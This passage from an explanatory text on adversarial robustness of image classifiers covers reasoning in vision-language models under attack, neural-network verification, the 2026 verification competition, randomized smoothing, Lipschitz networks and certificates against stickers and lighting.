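A defender can also use more computation after training, by letting a vision-language model reason before it answers. In a test of OpenAI's o1 on altered pictures, this reduced the attack success rate only slightly, from 46 to 39 per cent at the highest setting. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, suggest that reasoning helps more when the attacked pictures resemble what the model saw in training, as they do after adversarial training.

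They tested this on 200 pictures that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool a group of networks, hoping the pictures would also fool other models. The table gives the share of pictures that each model labelled correctly, with a short answer and with step-by-step reasoning. The LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the two larger models from 1,000.

| Model | Untouched, short | Untouched, reasoning | Attacked, short | Attacked, reasoning |
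|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no adversarial training | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA, light adversarial training | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| LLaVA, heavy adversarial training | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, 90 billion weights | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL, 72 billion weights | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

Reasoning improved accuracy on attacked pictures by a statistically significant amount only in the two adversarially trained models. McDonald and colleagues describe this as the rich getting richer, but that depends partly on measuring the gains in percentage points. The three LLaVA models got 13, 19 and 22 more pictures right with reasoning, and each of these gains was an increase of about 17 or 18 per cent over the model's earlier number of correct answers. The results show that reasoning is a poor substitute for adversarial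 training, since the ordinary LLaVA model with reasoning did much worse than either adversarially trained model without it.

Even the two largest models lost more than half their correct answers under attack, although larger networks had generally been more robust to Zimmerli and colleagues' masks and distortions. One likely reason is that the attack perturbations, unlike the masks, came from a search for changes that fool networks. All five models are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

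McDonald and colleagues also counted the gradient steps a white-box attack needed to make a model give a chosen wrong answer. To add computation crudely, they told the model to trust the text and repeated a sentence that correctly described the picture. With a very large limit of 64/255, five repetitions raised the average from 25.4 to 63.2 steps for the heavily trained LLaVA model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the ordinary one. At 16/255, the average for the lightly trained model also rose, from 18.8 to 27.2 steps, and no attack on the heavily trained model succeeded within 100 steps. These averages cover four pictures with three questions each. They measure how long an attack takes, and an attacker who has the weights can keep taking steps.

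## Proving that no failure remains within a stated limit

An attack may fail only because it was too weak. A certificate covers every change to one picture within the limit, including changes that no attack tried. For the toy cat-and-dog classifier, a certificate can be calculated by hand. At a limit of 4/255, the worst possible change lowers the cat's score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 0.48. The score started at 0.5, so no change within this limit can alter the classifier's output of "cat". At 5/255, the worst change lowers the score by 0.60, so an adversarial example exists and no certificate is possible.

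The calculation is easy because the toy classifier is a weighted sum, so the effect of changing one pixel doesn't depend on the values of the others, whereas in a deep network it does.

### Two cases for every undecided unit

Many image networks are built from on-off units called ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once it is fixed which units are on, the network becomes a weighted sum, and standard software can find its worst case.

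But changing the picture can switch units on or off. For a given picture and limit, some units stay on under every allowed change and some stay off. The rest are undecided, and an exact method may have to check every combination of their on and off states. Two undecided units give four cases, and 30 give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. At a thousand cases a second, checking them all would take more than 12 days for one picture. With 300 undecided units there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

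Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Checking networks is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input stands for a true-or-false statement, and the output reaches 1 only if the statements satisfy every rule of the puzzle. Proving that the output never reaches 1 then means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

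The worst case is not necessarily typical, though. Katz and colleagues' program let units temporarily break the on-off rule while it looked for a counterexample, repaired the violations one by one, and split a unit into two cases only when repairs were not enough. They used it on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that give aircraft advice on avoiding collisions. They proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Some of the original checks took days and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 standard checks on these networks, under a limit of about two minutes per check.

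### How bounds avoid most of the cases

Modern verifiers get much of their speed from using bounds. For example, a network might have one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units. The first unit outputs x when x is positive, the second outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The score is 1.5 minus the sum of the two outputs, and the defender wants to prove that it stays above zero.

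Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the crudest lower bound on the score is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to rule out a failure. This bound allows both outputs to be 1 at once, which no value of x can cause. A better method bounds each unit by a straight line. The first output never exceeds (1 + x)/2 and the second never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1, so the score never falls below 0.5. This method works without splitting either unit into cases, even though both are undecided.

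Verifiers carry such lines through all the layers of a network. If the final bound is too loose, they split one undecided unit and compute new bounds for each half. With 30 undecided units, each half contains about 537 million cases, and one successful bound proves that none of them contains a failure.

### The 2026 verification competition

The best programs in the latest annual competition work this way, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main track had 3,373 problems, many of which did not involve images. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

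The table gives the winner's results on some of the image problems.

| Networks | Weights | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
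| Traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel, while the transformer problems allowed a change of 1/255 to every value. The middle three sets also leave out pictures that a simple bounding method could prove safe, so these rows understate what verifiers can do. No program in the competition proved any picture safe for the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly limited to 1 and −1.

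One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. It may be right, but this set leaves out nearly all pictures with known adversarial examples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. The organisers counted ten of ACT's answers on other sets as incorrect.

### Smoothing a network with random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the network's internal structure altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use any classifier as a component and certify a majority vote built on top of it:

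1. Choose a noise level σ, such as 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.
2. Make many copies of the picture, adding separate random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
3. Run the network on each copy and count the labels.
4. Answer with the most common label, or decline to answer if its lead could be due to chance.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The vote then stays the same for every change to the picture with a Euclidean length below

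R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a value drawn from a bell curve has a 90 per cent chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above the average. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

R = 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The formula works because an attacker who changes the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, and the network's answers in the overlap can't change. At worst, the attacker moves the cloud towards the side that holds all the copies the network gets wrong. The share of correct copies then falls to Φ(1.28 − length/σ), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. A change of length 0.5 lowers the share from 90 to 61 per cent, so the majority vote is still correct, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to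 50 per cent.

A limit of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture allows a much longer change. If the attacker moves all 3,072 values by the full amount, the length is

√3,072 · 8/255 ≈ 1.74,

at which the share of correct copies could fall to 1.4 per cent. A radius of 0.64 guarantees safety only for per-value limits just under 3/255, so this certificate does not cover the usual threat model. To cover it with the same noise, the network would have to label about 99.975 per cent of the noisy copies correctly. With σ = 1, about 96 per cent would be enough, but the noise would then be as large as the whole brightness range. Even so, converting smoothing radii in this way has produced some of the best per-value guarantees, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

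Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone. A particular network may be robust beyond its certified radius, but proving this would require more information about the network.

In practice p_A is unknown, so the method estimates a cautious lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies of the picture. Each certificate has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, which could mean about ten false certificates in a test set of 10,000 pictures. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Answering without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system then declined to answer for 12 per cent of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can also make the vote close so that the system declines to answer.

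### Networks that limit their own sensitivity

A third kind of certificate takes a single pass through the network. A Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how fast a network's scores can change: if two pictures are a distance d apart, their scores are at most L · d apart. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate for Euclidean changes as

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L · √2).

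Every ordinary convolutional network has such a constant, but multiplying the limits for its layers usually gives a value too large to be useful. If each of 20 layers could double a distance, the product would be about a million. Designers therefore build networks from layers that can't increase distances, which makes L equal to 1, and train them to produce large gaps between scores. A lead of 1 then certifies a radius of 0.71.

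In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to two billion weights. On ImageNet, their largest network classified 57.0 per cent of untouched pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent at a radius of 36/255. That radius allows only a very small change, less than a tenth of a brightness step per value when spread evenly over an ImageNet picture.

At a radius of 1, a version of the Lipschitz network trained for larger changes reached 22.4 per cent. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports higher scores for smoothing, with 37 per cent for Cohen and colleagues in 2019, 45 per cent once adversarial training was added, and better results still for methods that use diffusion models, which need more computation. The Lipschitz network scores lower, but its guarantee has no chance of sampling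 error and needs little enough computation to be calculated for every picture a car's camera takes. However, the attention layers in transformers have no Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Why certified accuracy is so much lower

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is far below accuracy under attack. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained to be easy to verify. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test pictures.

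| CIFAR-10 network | Limit per value | Untouched pictures | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Seven layers, wider | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Seven layers | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Seven layers, wider | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison keeps 75.28 per cent accuracy under attack at 8/255, more than twice the best certified accuracy in the table at that limit (35.49 per cent). The certified record at this limit may be somewhat higher, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that Lipschitz-based methods lead there.

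Verifier timeouts explain little of the difference at 8/255. The first of the two networks has a true robust accuracy between 35.49 and 36.83 per cent on the test set, a narrow range for a deep network. The upper figure assumes that every picture on which the verifier timed out is safe. Timeouts matter more at 2/255. The wider network has the lower certified accuracy of the two, but it could have the higher true accuracy, because the verifier left 14.33 per cent of its pictures undecided.

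Most of the gap at 8/255 seems to come from the training. Training these networks to have tight bounds makes them so much less flexible that they misclassify more than 40 per cent of untouched pictures, none of which can count towards certified accuracy. Bunzel's top-ranked network classifies 93.6 per cent of untouched pictures correctly, but it wasn't trained to have tight bounds, so a verifier would probably time out on most of them. The defender can choose either a weaker network whose robustness she knows almost exactly or a stronger one for which she has only an upper bound on robustness.

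### Stable answers can be wrong

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. If a network confidently labels a stop sign "speed limit", a certificate may guarantee that no small change to the picture will alter that label. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true label while the system is in use. Certified accuracy excludes such errors because it is measured on labeled test pictures, but a new picture from the road has no label to check against.

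The proof also depends on the software that produces it. Most verifiers use a model of the network with exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a picture very close to a boundary may get one label in the proof and another in use. Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, had at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues would like verifiers to eventually output proofs that other software can check.

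### Rotation, light and stickers

The certificates so far cover small changes to pixel values, but a sticker makes large ones. Turning a 5 × 5 patch of colour pixels from black to white is a change of length 8.7, while the smoothed classifier's radius is 0.64. To certify against stickers, camera movement or lighting, someone first has to describe mathematically which pictures these effects can produce.

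One of the competition's test sets does this for a camera in a room. Software uses a 3D scan to work out how bright each pixel can be as the camera moves, and the verifier then tries to prove that the label holds for every combination of values within those ranges. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples for six. But the movements were tiny, such as a rotation of 0.00025° either way. Covering a turn of 10°, about the size at which Alcorn and colleagues found errors, would take 20,000 such proofs for a single axis. Fewer proofs would be needed if each covered a larger movement, but the wider pixel ranges would include more pictures that no camera could take, and the network might fail on one of those.

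A second network can describe changes that are hard to write as a formula. Another test set uses a network that has learned to draw slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier treats it and the digit classifier as one large network. The winner proved 64 of 72 cases and found counterexamples for the other eight. These proofs cover only slanted digits that the drawing network can produce, so a real slanted digit may fall outside the guarantee if that network has learned the effect imperfectly.

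Some lighting changes are easy to describe. Brightening a picture evenly, for example, adds the same number to every pixel value. If the toy classifier has about as many positive weights as negative ones, the effects on its score nearly cancel, and she could certify the cat against a brightness change of 50 steps, provided no value reaches the end of the scale. The same cat has an adversarial example at 5 steps (5/255) when the attacker may change each value separately. Real light is less uniform, and in Schack and colleagues' test, software recolouring did not reproduce the effect of a coloured lamp. A proof about recoloured pictures might therefore not hold under the lamp.

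If a sticker's size is known, counting votes can prove that it won't change a classifier's answer. Suppose the classifier divides a picture 32 pixels wide into 32 overlapping vertical strips, each four pixels wide, with the last few wrapping round to the left edge. It classifies each strip separately, and the label with the most votes wins. A sticker five pixels wide touches at most eight strips, so it can change at most eight votes. If "stop sign" gets 24 votes and the runner-up gets six, the sticker can at most narrow this to 16 against 14, so "stop sign" still wins, whatever is printed on the sticker.

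This method reduces accuracy because each strip shows only an eighth of the picture. The certificate also depends on the sticker's size in the picture, which changes as the car approaches. At half the distance, the same sticker is ten pixels wide and touches up to 13 strips, so a lead of 18 votes is no longer enough.
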